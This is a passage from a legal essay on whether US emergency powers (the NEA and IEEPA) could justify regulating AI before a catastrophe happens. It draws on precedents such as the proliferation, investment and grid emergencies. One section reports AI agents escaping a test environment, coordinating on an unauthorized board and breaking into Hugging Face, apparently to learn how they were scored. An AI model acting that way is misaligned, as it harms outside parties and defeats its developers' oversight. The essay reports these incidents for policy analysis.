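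A better objection is that Congress used the word "emergency" in two different senses in the four statutes. The PREP Act and the drug law distinguish a disease that is an emergency from one that may become an emergency, which suggests that the word alone would not have covered the second case. But the Federal Power Act includes imminent danger in its definition of a "grid security emergency", and the Stafford Act includes the threat of a catastrophe in its definition of an emergency.

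The NEA also differs from all four because it doesn't describe any kind of emergency. It doesn't mention floods, wars or epidemics, and nobody thinks it excludes those, so the fact that it doesn't mention future harms either is weak evidence that Congress meant to exclude them.

Congress seems to require a danger to be closer before it lets the government give orders to private companies, though four statutes are a small sample. The PREP Act and the drug law have the loosest wording, and they mostly remove legal obstacles for companies that want to help. In 2007 the health secretary used the PREP Act for a vaccine against H5N1 bird flu, although there was no pandemic. The grid provision lets the government give orders to private companies, but only if the danger is imminent, and each order expires after 15 days unless the government renews it. Orders A and C would also coerce private companies.

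### What "speculative" can mean

Opponents of an AI declaration would probably call the danger speculative. That could mean that it is unlikely, that it is far off or that the evidence for it is weak. These are different complaints, and a danger can be open to one without the others:

| Danger | Chance | Timing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth, as NASA saw it on February 18, 2025 | 3.1% | December 2032 | Strong: telescopes had measured its orbit |
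| A corroding dam that will collapse without repairs (invented) | 90% | In 25 to 30 years | Strong: engineers have inspected it |
| An anonymous bomb threat against a full stadium (invented) | 1% | Tonight | Weak: one phone call |
| The AI catastrophe in the running example | 5% | Within ten years | Weak: expert opinion |

Most people would call only the bomb threat an emergency, because the police would have to decide tonight whether to clear the stadium. Yet it has the lowest probability and the weakest evidence in the table, so a low probability alone cannot rule out an AI emergency, especially when the possible harm is enormous. The dam is nearly certain to collapse, but there are decades to repair it. Of the objections, distance in time bears most directly on the word "emergency".

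Even so, a president cannot tell from a ten-year forecast alone how soon the danger might arrive. If the 5 percent chance is spread evenly over the decade, the chance in the first year is half a percent, which gives some reason to hurry. If it all falls in the last two years, the chance in the first year is zero and Congress has eight years to act, so the president has no reason to hurry.

Weak evidence creates another problem, because experts with very different opinions can produce the same average estimate. If 20 experts all put the risk at 5 percent, they agree that it is modest. The average is also 5 percent if 19 of them see no risk and one is certain of disaster.

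Good evidence can show when a danger has passed. Within a week, new observations of the asteroid had reduced the estimated chance of impact almost to zero, and any emergency based on that estimate could have ended. It's unclear what observation would similarly lower the risk in an AI forecast, so a president who relied on one ought to say in the proclamation what evidence would show that the danger had receded.

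The statutes in the previous table use a different term to address each of these complaints. "Credible" is mainly about evidence, "significant potential" is mainly about probability, and "imminent" is about time. The NEA contains none of these terms, so a president would satisfy its text as easily with a poor forecast as with a good one, unless the word "emergency" itself implies a stricter standard.

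### The dispute over a climate emergency

Climate change is the hardest case for any definition of emergency that requires surprise. Scientists have predicted it for decades, it develops slowly, and some of the damage has already happened. In 2021 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Earl Blumenauer and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would have required the president to declare a national emergency over climate change. Congress did not pass it. President Biden considered declaring an emergency but never did.

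In a 2020 article, *Exceptional Circumstances*, Berkeley law professor Daniel Farber compared climate change with immigration, imports and the coronavirus. He had argued a year earlier that a climate emergency would be more legitimate than the one at the border, where crossings had fallen over the years while the climate was getting worse. The case for urgency is that carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so waiting makes later damage harder to avoid. On this view, climate change meets the gas leak test because action is needed now even though the worst harm comes later.

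Canaparo and Larkin cite Biden's interest in declaring a climate emergency as an example of presidents using emergency powers for a political agenda. They add that he was also considering an emergency declaration over the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. They object to treating foreseeable events as emergencies, which would exclude climate change almost by definition. Goitein, whose politics are very different, describes emergencies as sudden and unexpected, which would also exclude it.

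*Tariff Wars* (Im, 2025), an article in a Princeton law journal, proposed limiting economic emergencies under IEEPA to "a sudden or acute disruption" and excluding longstanding conditions such as trade deficits. Under that test, a particular heat wave or crop failure might qualify, but the warming trend probably would not.

The opponents seem to have the stronger argument about the ordinary meaning of "emergency". The case for immediate action on climate change was strong in 2000 and 2010, and it will be strong in 2030. A problem that stays equally urgent for decades is very serious, but it is also the kind of problem legislatures exist to handle. But this view rewards neglect, because a danger that Congress ignores for long enough becomes too familiar to count as an emergency.

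Presidents with other priorities could also use a broad definition. Goitein notes that President Trump declared an energy emergency in 2025 to increase fossil fuel production.

An AI catastrophe could be sudden, and a jump in what models can do might count as an acute change even before it caused harm. Climate change, by contrast, is a steady trend that researchers have watched for half a century. But the evidence for climate change is far better, because scientists can measure the warming and much of the damage, while the AI forecast consists of opinions about an event with no precedent. A court that rejected a climate emergency because it was long foreseen would not have to reject an AI emergency for the same reason, but it could question whether the danger exists.

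### From a forecast to a harm under way

Whether an AI emergency fits the word "emergency" depends a good deal on what has already happened when the president signs. (IEEPA, the basis for Order B, has its own test, which uses the word "threat".)

Suppose that the president has only the 5 percent estimate. The president would need to explain why the declaration comes now. If the experts gave the same estimate last year, nothing has changed, and the danger is an ongoing one, like that to the house near the fault. The best explanation would be a deadline, such as the start in four months of a training run that experts consider especially dangerous. Without a deadline, the ordinary meaning of "emergency" weighs against the declaration. The president would have to rely on the Act's lack of a definition, and perhaps on the courts' reluctance to supply one.

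In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That August, the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The report found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

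Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced serious containment failures that summer, according to LawAI. Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's director of US policy, said the issues had gone "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and a government able to respond before the next major incident.

After these events, the president could base a proclamation on AI agents escaping from their developers and breaking into other companies' computers, rather than on a possible catastrophe. The escapes and break-ins have already happened, and they were sudden. The president would still be acting partly to prevent something worse, as any government does when it responds to a first attack.

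The incidents should also change the forecast, though how much is debatable. If such a break-in is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, raises the 5 percent estimate to about 14 percent. If the break-in is only 1.2 times as likely, the estimate rises to about 6 percent. The cooperation among hundreds of agents could be a reason to choose the higher ratio, but they were mostly trying to find out how they would be graded, which could be a reason to choose the lower one.

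Each warning makes the next incident easier to foresee. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack itself had been foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If an emergency had to be unforeseen, better evidence of danger would weaken the president's case for declaring one. That absurd result is a good reason to treat urgency, rather than surprise, as the core meaning of "emergency".

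Delay matters more, because a president who declared the emergency on March 1, 2027, would be acting about eight months after the break-in. Congress could have held hearings and passed a law on incident reporting in that time. The president would need to point to something newer, or explain why eight months had not been enough for Congress to act.

The incidents also support some orders better than others. They would help justify Order C if the named data centers were running agents that had escaped before and might escape again. They give less support to Order A, which requires a license to train any model above a set size, including models from companies that have never had such a failure.

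If AI agents were shutting down hospitals and power stations in several states, that would be an emergency by any of the definitions above. The attacks would be sudden, people would need help immediately, and Congress might not be able to act within hours. Opponents could no longer object that the harm from these attacks was still in the future, so they would turn to what each order does. Closing the data centers that run the agents would be an obvious response. Order A would still have to be justified by future harm, because requiring a license to train the next model would not stop the agents already attacking the hospitals.

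## Past declarations aimed at harms that had not happened

Presidents have declared emergencies over feared harms since at least 1990, when George H. W. Bush declared one over the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Almost all of these declarations relied on IEEPA and concerned threats from abroad. No court seems to have decided in a dispute over them whether a harm that has not happened can be a national emergency, so the declarations are mainly evidence of what presidents have done and Congress has tolerated.

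### Weapons, uranium and influenza

On November 14, 1994, President Clinton replaced Bush's order with a broader one, Executive Order 12938 (White House, *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 1994). He found that the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons "constitutes an unusual and extraordinary threat". He neither cited nor predicted an attack on the United States. He invoked IEEPA and the Arms Export Control Act, which covers weapons sales and does not require an emergency declaration.

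The order directed the Commerce Department to prohibit exports of any goods, technology or services that would help a foreign country acquire such weapons, and to require licenses. The department also had to keep regulating what Americans did, so an engineer who advised a foreign missile program could break the rules without shipping anything. Countries with comparable export controls were exempt.

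Clinton treated harms that had already happened more severely than those that were only feared. If a country used chemical or biological weapons illegally, sanctions followed unless the Secretary of State decided otherwise. If it had only prepared to use them or stockpiled them, sanctions were optional. A president worried about AI could copy this design by requiring reports from developers now and closing data centers only after a serious incident.

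The emergency over the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction was 29 years old when Visual Compliance (2023) reprinted a renewal notice. An earlier notice, reprinted in Visual Compliance's *Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation Continuation of National Emergency* (2013), lists amendments in 1998 and 2005. The emergency has no obvious end, because some government will probably always want these weapons.

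On June 21, 2000, Clinton issued Executive Order 13159, which declared an emergency over the risk of nuclear proliferation from the large amount of weapons-usable material in Russia. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia was converting 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from old warheads into fuel for American power plants. Clinton worried that Russia's creditors might seize property connected with the agreement and wreck the deal, so he used IEEPA to freeze that property and protect it from their lawsuits. Presidents usually freeze a foreign government's assets to punish it.

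The last shipment of fuel arrived in December 2013. President Obama, who had replaced Clinton's order in 2012, ended the emergency in 2015. Officials could tell when the danger had passed because they could count the tons of uranium.

Obama's declaration on H1N1 influenza, signed on October 23, 2009, was only partly anticipatory. The virus had already killed about a thousand Americans, but hospital care had not collapsed, and Obama based the proclamation on the possibility that rising illness would overburden hospitals. He invoked section 1135 of the Social Security Act, the waiver provision that President Trump used for COVID-19 in 2020. The waivers let hospitals, for instance, screen flu patients at a separate site instead of in the emergency room. Hospitals had little reason to sue over waivers that relieved them of duties, and Obama let the emergency lapse after a year.

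### Elections and communications equipment

In Executive Order 13848, signed on September 12, 2018, President Trump declared an emergency over foreign interference in elections, while acknowledging there was no evidence that a foreign power had changed the result or vote count in any US election. But Russia had already done part of the harm by stealing and leaking Democratic emails and spreading propaganda during the 2016 campaign.

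The order, which relied on IEEPA, gives the Director of National Intelligence 45 days after each federal election to assess whether foreigners interfered. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security then have another 45 days to evaluate the effect. After that, the government can freeze the assets of those responsible. Trump thus declared the emergency in advance but allowed sanctions only after interference occurred. The Treasury first used the order in September 2019, against Russians it accused of trying to influence the 2018 midterms.

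Trump renewed this emergency on August 31, 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Foreign Interference* (2026) bases the continuing threat on the "ability" of people abroad to interfere. An AI proclamation could similarly cite, for example, a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. But foreign governments have interfered in elections before, so there is much better evidence that they might do it again than there is for any forecast of an AI catastrophe.

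Executive Order 13873, signed on May 15, 2019, concerned communications equipment and software from foreign adversaries. Trump found that adversaries were exploiting weaknesses in this technology for spying and other cyberattacks, which could have catastrophic effects. So some harm was under way, and he feared worse. He identified the threat itself as the country's "unrestricted acquisition and use" of the technology. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Securing the Information and* (2026), which renewed the emergency that May, repeats the phrase.

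IEEPA again supplied the power. In 2024 the Commerce Department used the order to ban Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software in the United States. In January 2025 it issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. The department based both bans largely on what a foreign government could make a company do.

This emergency is the only one in the group that led to a notable court fight. In August 2020 Trump relied on it to prohibit business with the Chinese owner of TikTok. Two federal judges blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions because IEEPA protects personal communications and the exchange of informational materials. Neither held that there was no emergency. But in *Marland v. Trump*, one of them, Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia, weighed the danger from TikTok against the harm a ban would do to people who earned their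 living on the app, and observed that the government had described the danger in hypothetical terms. A forecast of harm could therefore satisfy the NEA and still carry little weight when a judge decides whether to suspend a rule.

### The 2023 emergency over sensitive technologies

President Biden came closest to declaring an AI emergency on August 9, 2023, when he signed the White House's *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), also known as Executive Order 14105. The order declared an emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. An annex named only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern.

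Biden's reasoning had four steps:

1. These countries pursue long-term strategies to acquire advanced technology, and they remove the barriers between civilian and military research.
2. Progress in the three fields will make possible better weapons, codebreaking and other military advantages.
3. American investors bring companies more than money, including management help, prestige and introductions to skilled people.
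4. Some American investments therefore "risk exacerbating this threat".

The foreign progress and the American investments already existed, but the new weapons and broken codes were still in the future. Biden found that the countries "are exploiting or have the ability to exploit" American investment, so the finding could be true even if none of them had exploited any. He named no company, weapon or past investment and did not estimate how likely the harm was. A president with a forecast that put the chance of harm at 5 percent would have more evidence than this order presented.

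Rulemaking under the emergency was also slow. Biden told the Treasury to take public comments before issuing rules, although the department might well have been able to skip that step under the foreign affairs exemption. The Treasury asked for initial comments on the day of the order and received 60 letters. It published a full draft in June 2024 and received more than 40 further letters, according to the final rule, the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024). That rule took effect on January 2, 2025, almost 17 months after the declaration.

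If an emergency is something that requires immediate action, as a gas leak does, Biden's declaration looks like a poor example. His defenders could say that writing the rules was the immediate action, and that a hasty rule might have blocked harmless investments. But the rules took 17 months, which is enough time for Congress to write rules too.

The final rule sorts investments into two groups. Americans must tell the Treasury about some of them, usually within 30 days of completing the deal, and may not make others at all. For AI, Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions* sets out when a Chinese developer is off limits:

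- It develops a system exclusively designed or intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance.
- It trains a system with more than 10^25 computational operations, a level that the largest models had reached by 2023.
- It trains a system with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

An American venture capital fund cannot legally buy a tenth of a private company in Shanghai that is training a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, even if the model is meant only for teaching children arithmetic. If the company used 5 × 10^23 operations, the fund could invest but would have to notify the Treasury, because the notification threshold is 10^23. The fund could invest in an American company training a model of any size without notifying the Treasury.

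An emergency declaration has therefore already led to a federal rule that depends on how much computing a developer uses to train a model, the same measure Order A might use for its licensing threshold. But that rule covers only investments in developers with the required connection to China, and it does not regulate the training itself. Biden separately extended an older emergency over cyberattacks to cover cloud companies whose foreign customers train large AI models, as the White House told Congress.

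The investment rule may have escaped a court challenge partly because it is narrow. It exempts publicly traded shares and many small stakes in investment funds, and some business groups supported its limited approach. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that the department received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. A licensing rule for American AI developers would affect fewer parties but cost them far more, and they could easily afford to sue.

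### How Congress took over the investment rules

In 2018 Congress considered regulating outbound investment but weakened or dropped the provisions, partly because of business pressure, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) recounts. Five years later Biden used an emergency declaration to do what Congress had declined to do. A president who used one to regulate AI after Congress had rejected an AI bill would be in a similar position.

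Congress eventually came to support the outbound investment program. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, became law on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense bill. It placed the program in the Defense Production Act, which a president can use without an emergency. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains that the aim was largely to give the program its own legal basis, so that it would not depend entirely on executive orders.

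The statute goes further than Biden's order. It covers Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as well as China, and it adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which travel at least five times the speed of sound. It also lets the president use IEEPA sanctions against certain people and companies linked to China's defense or surveillance industries, as Latham & Watkins notes. The statute's provisions last seven years, whereas a president can renew an emergency indefinitely.

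The Treasury has until March 13, 2027 to issue regulations under the new law. The existing rule applies until then, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), so the Shanghai purchase would still be illegal today. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed a much stricter replacement, which would prohibit investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The proposal would remove the thresholds for training and end use, so an investor in the smaller Shanghai model would be barred from investing instead of having to file a form. It would also add biotechnology to the prohibited sectors.

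The draft calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, which does not mean that a system surpasses humans. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reported that the proposal would exempt investments of $50,000 or less and many financial investments, including stock purchases. The public can comment until December 7, 2026.

Congress's new law did not end the emergency. Trump renewed it on August 3, 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026) reuses much of Biden's wording and does not mention the COINS Act. Trump may have renewed the emergency because the current rule was written under it. Still, the renewal is a problem for anyone who defends early declarations as a stopgap until Congress acts, because this one was still in effect eight months after Congress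 had acted.

The president's lawyers could argue that Congress knew Biden had declared an emergency over future dangers and chose to build on his program. A challenger could answer that Congress approved the investment rules but not the declaration, since it moved the rules into a law that requires no emergency. The challenger seems to be right about the law, but the example is still politically encouraging for a president who wants to regulate AI early. Biden declared the emergency first, Congress legislated 28 months later, and the rules survived a change of president. This worked because both parties wanted to restrict investment in China, but they may not agree on licensing American companies.

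### Energy and the power grid

The clearest domestic example is Trump's energy emergency of January 20, 2025. In Executive Order 14156 he found that the country's insufficient supply of energy was an "unusual and extraordinary threat", a phrase from IEEPA, a statute he did not invoke. He described high prices as a present harm. He also predicted that matters would soon get much worse because new technology would need so much power, a forecast that was partly about AI.

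Trump invoked a military construction law and told agencies to use whatever emergency authorities they had to speed up energy projects. The Interior Department then announced that it would cut environmental reviews from up to a year to about 14 days for some projects, and from about two years to 28 days for more complex ones. The Energy Department also cited the emergency in May 2025 when it ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open, but its power to do that comes from the Federal Power Act and doesn't depend on a declaration. Fifteen states have sued over the energy emergency.

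On August 26, 2026, Trump declared another emergency about electricity, this time over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the network of large power stations and high-voltage lines. The Federal Register text, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), numbers it Executive Order 14421, though some lawyers cite it as 14420. It revives the subject of an order that Trump signed on May 1, 2020, the White House's *Executive Order Securing United States Bulk Power System*. Both rely on IEEPA, and they differ as follows:

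| | 2020 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of concern | "Foreign adversaries" | Suppliers tied to governments under US arms restrictions, and others the Energy Secretary identifies |
| Equipment | Transformers, turbines, control systems and similar items | Also inverters, battery storage and related software and remote access |
| Equipment already installed | Officials recommend how to isolate or replace it | The Energy Secretary may order its disconnection or removal |
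| Dangers | Sabotage and cyberattack | Also a cutoff of foreign supplies |
| Deadline for rules | 150 days | 120 days, or December 24, 2026 |

Trump did not mention a successful attack on the American grid in either order. In 2020 he warned of "potentially catastrophic effects", and in 2026 he wrote that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors". He also cited AI and data centers in 2026, but only because their demand for electricity would make a blackout more damaging.

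The Energy Department issued a prohibition order under the 2020 declaration, as Baker McKenzie notes. On his first day in office, President Biden suspended Trump's order for 90 days, and he let the emergency lapse in May 2021. For the next five years the country had no declared emergency over foreign equipment in the grid, and the feared catastrophe did not happen. This makes it harder to believe that the threat was urgent in 2020, though it does not prove the danger was imaginary, since a backdoor does no visible damage until someone uses it.

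### What the practice supports

The cases can be sorted by whether harm to the United States had begun and by where the president located the problem:

| | Foreign target | Domestic target |
|---|---|---|
| The feared harm had not begun | Weapons proliferation (1994), Russian uranium (2000), power grid (2020 and 2026), sensitive technologies (2023) | None |
| Some harm had begun, and the president feared worse | Elections (2018), communications equipment (2019) | Influenza (2009), energy (2025) |

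Some of these placements are debatable. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, for example, though not against Americans on American soil.

The presidents in the top row all identified the threat as a condition that already existed, such as a stockpile of uranium, foreign technical progress or unrestricted imports, rather than a future event. A president could do the same with AI by citing the unrestricted training of models that can help people build biological weapons. This would answer the objection that an emergency must "actually exist", but a president could describe almost any worry as a present condition, and the wording alone can't show that the condition is urgent.

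The two domestic emergencies mostly relaxed rules. Obama's proclamation let hospitals depart from federal requirements, and Trump's order sped up permits for energy companies. In the foreign cases, presidents were much more willing to impose restrictions, often on Americans such as exporters, utilities and investors. Order A would impose restrictions in a domestic emergency, which none of these examples did.

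Congress has tolerated the foreign emergencies for decades, and that carries some legal weight. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of American claims against Iran partly because Congress had long known that presidents settled such claims and had not objected. The president's lawyers could make the same argument about anticipatory emergencies, pointing first to more than 30 years of export controls and sanctions over weapons proliferation.

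However, Congress's silence is weaker evidence than it looks. Members may have chosen not to force a vote because they expected a veto or liked the policies. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, 2025) places IEEPA at the center of the modern US sanctions system, and a member who favors sanctions on weapons dealers has no reason to ask whether proliferation is really an emergency. By contrast, when Trump declared the energy emergency, opponents forced a Senate vote within six weeks and lost 47 to 52.

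Courts have rarely approved or rejected the practice, for a similar reason. Foreign governments and companies often have limited rights in American courts, and the hospitals and energy companies benefited from the declarations that affected them and so had little reason to sue.

Of the three AI orders, Order B has the best support because presidents have repeatedly restricted foreign access to technology before it caused harm. But Order B covers every foreign person, while most of these presidents singled out certain countries or suppliers. Even Clinton's proliferation order, which applied worldwide, exempted countries with adequate controls. A president could narrow Order B in the same way.

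The best precedent for Order C is the 2026 grid order, which lets an official require equipment inside the United States to be disconnected before anyone has misused it. That power covers only equipment with the required foreign connection, and the first rules are not due until December 24. None of these declarations is comparable to Order A, which would use a feared harm to make American companies get permission for work they do at home, with no foreign party involved. Courts sometimes treat a power's novelty as a reason to doubt it.

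## What the International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires

Most of the anticipatory declarations relied on IEEPA, which requires a president to meet several conditions besides declaring an emergency.

Congress wrote the limits in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) after long experience with a law that had almost none. It had passed section 5(b) of the Trading With the Enemy Act of 1917 for use in wartime, but from 1933 presidents also used it in peacetime, sometimes for purposes that had little to do with foreigners. In August 1941 Franklin Roosevelt used it to restrict consumer credit and fight inflation, treating shops that sold household goods on credit as "banking institutions", which the law covered. The House Committee on International Relations' *Trading With the Enemy Act* (1977), a report on the bill that became IEEPA, describes section 5(b) as "essentially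 an unlimited grant of authority".

Congress kept section 5(b) for declared wars. In other emergencies, a measure under U.S. Congress' *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977) has to meet five conditions:

1. There is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's national security, foreign policy or economy, and the president has declared a national emergency over it.
2. The threat comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States.
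3. The measure deals with that threat and serves no other purpose.
4. The measure regulates certain financial dealings, or property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.
5. The measure does not regulate anything the statute exempts, including personal communications and "informational materials".

### Whether "threat" covers future harm

A president who wants to act early can more easily meet the requirement of a "threat" than that of an "emergency", because "threat" ordinarily refers to harm that may come, as when a dam is at risk of bursting but has not yet burst.

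Other parts of IEEPA support this reading. In 2001 Congress let the president confiscate foreign property, but only if the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or "has been attacked". Under another clause, the president may block gifts of food and medicine if they would endanger American forces that are fighting or face "imminent involvement in hostilities". Congress wrote attack and imminence into these provisions but required only a threat in the general test. This contrast is better evidence than a comparison between the NEA and disaster laws, because all the wording is in one statute.

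The House Committee on International Relations also gave an example that helps the president. The statute behind US export controls was temporary in 1977 and had lapsed several times. The committee wrote that if it lapsed again, the president could declare an emergency over the lapse and use IEEPA to keep the controls running. Such a lapse is highly foreseeable, because Congress sets the expiry dates of its own laws. It also does no immediate harm, since the danger lies in what someone might export later. President George W. Bush declared this kind of emergency in August 2001.

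A challenger could reply that the president must still declare a national emergency over the threat, and that a real threat is not an emergency until someone needs to act on it. But in explaining the bill, the committee wrote that the section "defines national emergency as" an unusual and extraordinary threat of foreign origin. If so, a president who shows the threat has also shown the emergency. Elsewhere in the report, however, the committee insisted on "a real emergency", so the explanation may be a loose summary. The safer conclusion is that IEEPA covers harms that have not happened, but it remains unsettled whether the need to act must also be urgent.

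### Whether a lasting condition can be unusual

The "unusual and extraordinary" requirement is harder to satisfy. The committee wrote that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief" and "not to be equated with normal, ongoing problems". An opponent of declaring an AI emergency would argue that AI has been advancing for years, that people have warned about it for almost as long, and that a danger expected to last a decade is an ongoing problem.

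However, neither "rare" nor "brief" is in the statute. The committee also considered a fixed time limit on emergencies but rejected it to give the president enough flexibility for "unforeseen contingencies". It probably expected emergencies to be short but did not make that a legal requirement.

A threat can also last a long time without becoming normal. The spread of nuclear weapons has worried presidents for decades, but it would be strange to call it normal. It is much harder to call a trade deficit unusual when it has lasted just as long and businesses have built their plans around it. If every long-standing difficulty qualified, the words "unusual and extraordinary" would have no effect.

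An AI catastrophe would have no precedent, so the threat of one is unusual in the ordinary sense of the word. Even a 5 percent chance of catastrophe could be extraordinary because the harm would be so severe, though the same chance of a recession in the next ten years would be very good news. The president's case would be weaker if the proclamation described the threat as AI progress in general, which has become routine. It would be better to name something new, such as a model that can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish without help.

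### A source outside the United States

The second condition depends on who or what would cause the catastrophe. A single forecast can combine very different possibilities:

| How the catastrophe might happen | Where the threat comes from |
|---|---|
| A foreign terrorist group uses an American model to make a biological weapon | Mostly abroad |
| A foreign government steals an American model and uses it to attack power grids | Mostly abroad |
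| A foreign company loses control of its own model | Abroad |
| An American company loses control of a model in a Texas data center | The United States |
| An American extremist uses an American model to make a biological weapon | The United States |

A president who wants to regulate American developers is probably most worried about the last two rows. The Center for American Progress suggested a way to bring them under IEEPA. It asked the White House to explore whether a model that an American company develops and uses at home could still have a foreign source, because developers train and run such models on foreign-made chips. If so, the president could regulate transactions and payments connected with a dangerous model. The center offered this as an idea to investigate and did not say that it would work. (It also quoted the statute as requiring an "unusual or extraordinary" threat. The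 word is "and", which makes the test harder to meet.)

The argument is mistaken because the source of a machine's parts is not necessarily the source of the danger. Suppose an American company trains two identical models, one on chips from Taiwan and one on chips from Arizona. Both would pose the same risk of escaping or helping someone build a weapon. If moving the chip factory to Arizona would not reduce the threat, it is hard to see how the factory in Taiwan could be its source.

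Another weakness of the chip argument is that it would cover far too much. Cars, phones and hospital equipment contain foreign chips, so almost any American product that became dangerous would have a partly foreign source. The 1977 committee did not want IEEPA to be a power "to respond to purely domestic circumstances". The argument is also novel. The center's notes quote the Congressional Research Service's finding that, as of 2024, no president had used IEEPA for a policy with primarily domestic effects. The notes add that some scholars think a president could, because the world's economies are so interconnected.

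A president could make a better argument by treating AI catastrophe as a single threat. Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points in the forecast come from foreign misuse and foreign developers, and the other 3 come from accidents and misuse at home. Two-fifths of the threat would then come from abroad, and a court could call that a "substantial part". A challenger would answer that a foreign terrorist with a chatbot and an accident in Texas are separate threats, and that putting both into the same proclamation doesn't make the accident foreign. The challenger seems right where the causes are this different, though the distinction would be less clear if, say, foreign hackers caused the accident.

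Other writers have given little attention to IEEPA as a basis for regulating American companies. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered whether the Trump administration could force developers to submit new models for government vetting. They dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act together in two sentences, writing that both would require "stretched interpretations" that courts would probably reject, and proposed voluntary testing instead. They gave little argument and did not discuss chips, but their conclusion about mandatory vetting seems correct.

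### What it means to "deal with" a threat

The tariff cases produced the most useful court ruling on the third condition. In early 2025, President Trump imposed tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, saying their governments had done too little to stop drug trafficking. That May, the Court of International Trade, a federal court that hears customs disputes, ruled in *V.O.S. Selections v. United States* that these tariffs did not "deal with" the trafficking.

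The court read "deal with" as requiring a direct link between a measure and the problem. A dam deals with flooding by holding back the river, but a tariff on lawful goods does not stop drugs. The government argued that the tariffs pressured foreign governments to act against traffickers, which the court considered too indirect. If such pressure were enough, any measure that hurt another country could count as dealing with any complaint about that country.

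This test may be too strict for ordinary sanctions, which often work through pressure. The Iranian assets that the United States froze in 1979 had not caused the hostage crisis, but the Supreme Court described such assets in *Dames & Moore* as a "bargaining chip".

The government appealed and lost, first in the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit and then in the Supreme Court. Both courts decided whether IEEPA authorized the tariffs in the first place, and neither decision depended on the words "deal with". Challengers can therefore still cite the trade court's reading, but other courts need not follow it.

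It would limit how a president could justify Order B. A ban on foreign users directly reduces the risk that a foreign group will misuse an American model. But if the president imposed the ban to make other governments pass AI safety laws, and promised to lift it when they did, it would look much like the drug tariffs.

Order B would also do little about accidents at home. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a ban on foreign users would not have prevented the break-in. A president could hardly justify Order B by citing that incident as the threat, although it might be evidence of what the same technology could do in foreign hands.

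IEEPA also requires a new declaration for any new threat, so the president cannot safely base AI rules on an emergency declared over a different threat. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses this problem through a real order that resembled Order B. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. The department relied on export controls, and the essay examines whether IEEPA would have been a better basis.

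The essay calls IEEPA "even shakier" for three reasons. First, IEEPA exempts informational materials. Second, the existing emergency over communications technology, Executive Order 13873, concerns technology entering the country and directs officials to identify particular foreign adversaries. Third, the Treasury office that runs most IEEPA sanctions has no close equivalent to the confidential letter that the Commerce Department used to impose its license requirement on Anthropic.

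Only the first reason would be a serious problem for Order B. In that case, the president declares a new emergency, so there is no mismatch with the old one. IEEPA also allows the president to act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", which seems broad enough to include a letter to a company.

### Property with a foreign interest

IEEPA limits what the president can regulate, even when the threat is foreign. Apart from some financial dealings, its main power covers only property in which a foreign country or national "has any interest". The House Committee on International Relations explained that the president would no longer be able to regulate "purely domestic" transactions in peacetime. As examples of past abuses, it cited controls on Americans who hoarded gold and on American businesses that lent to consumers.

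The phrase "any interest" is broad, and the Treasury has long read it that way. A contract to supply a German company with an AI service gives that company an interest, so the president could regulate the contract. As the Harvard Law Review essay notes, US sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services.

If an American company trains a model in the United States with its own money, staff and data center, there may be no foreign interest to regulate. Using foreign-made chips would not usually create one, because the manufacturer gives up its interest when it sells them. The president might have authority if a foreign company leased the chips to the developer or was still owed money for them. But a developer could avoid an order on that basis by buying its chips outright, which would not make the model any safer.

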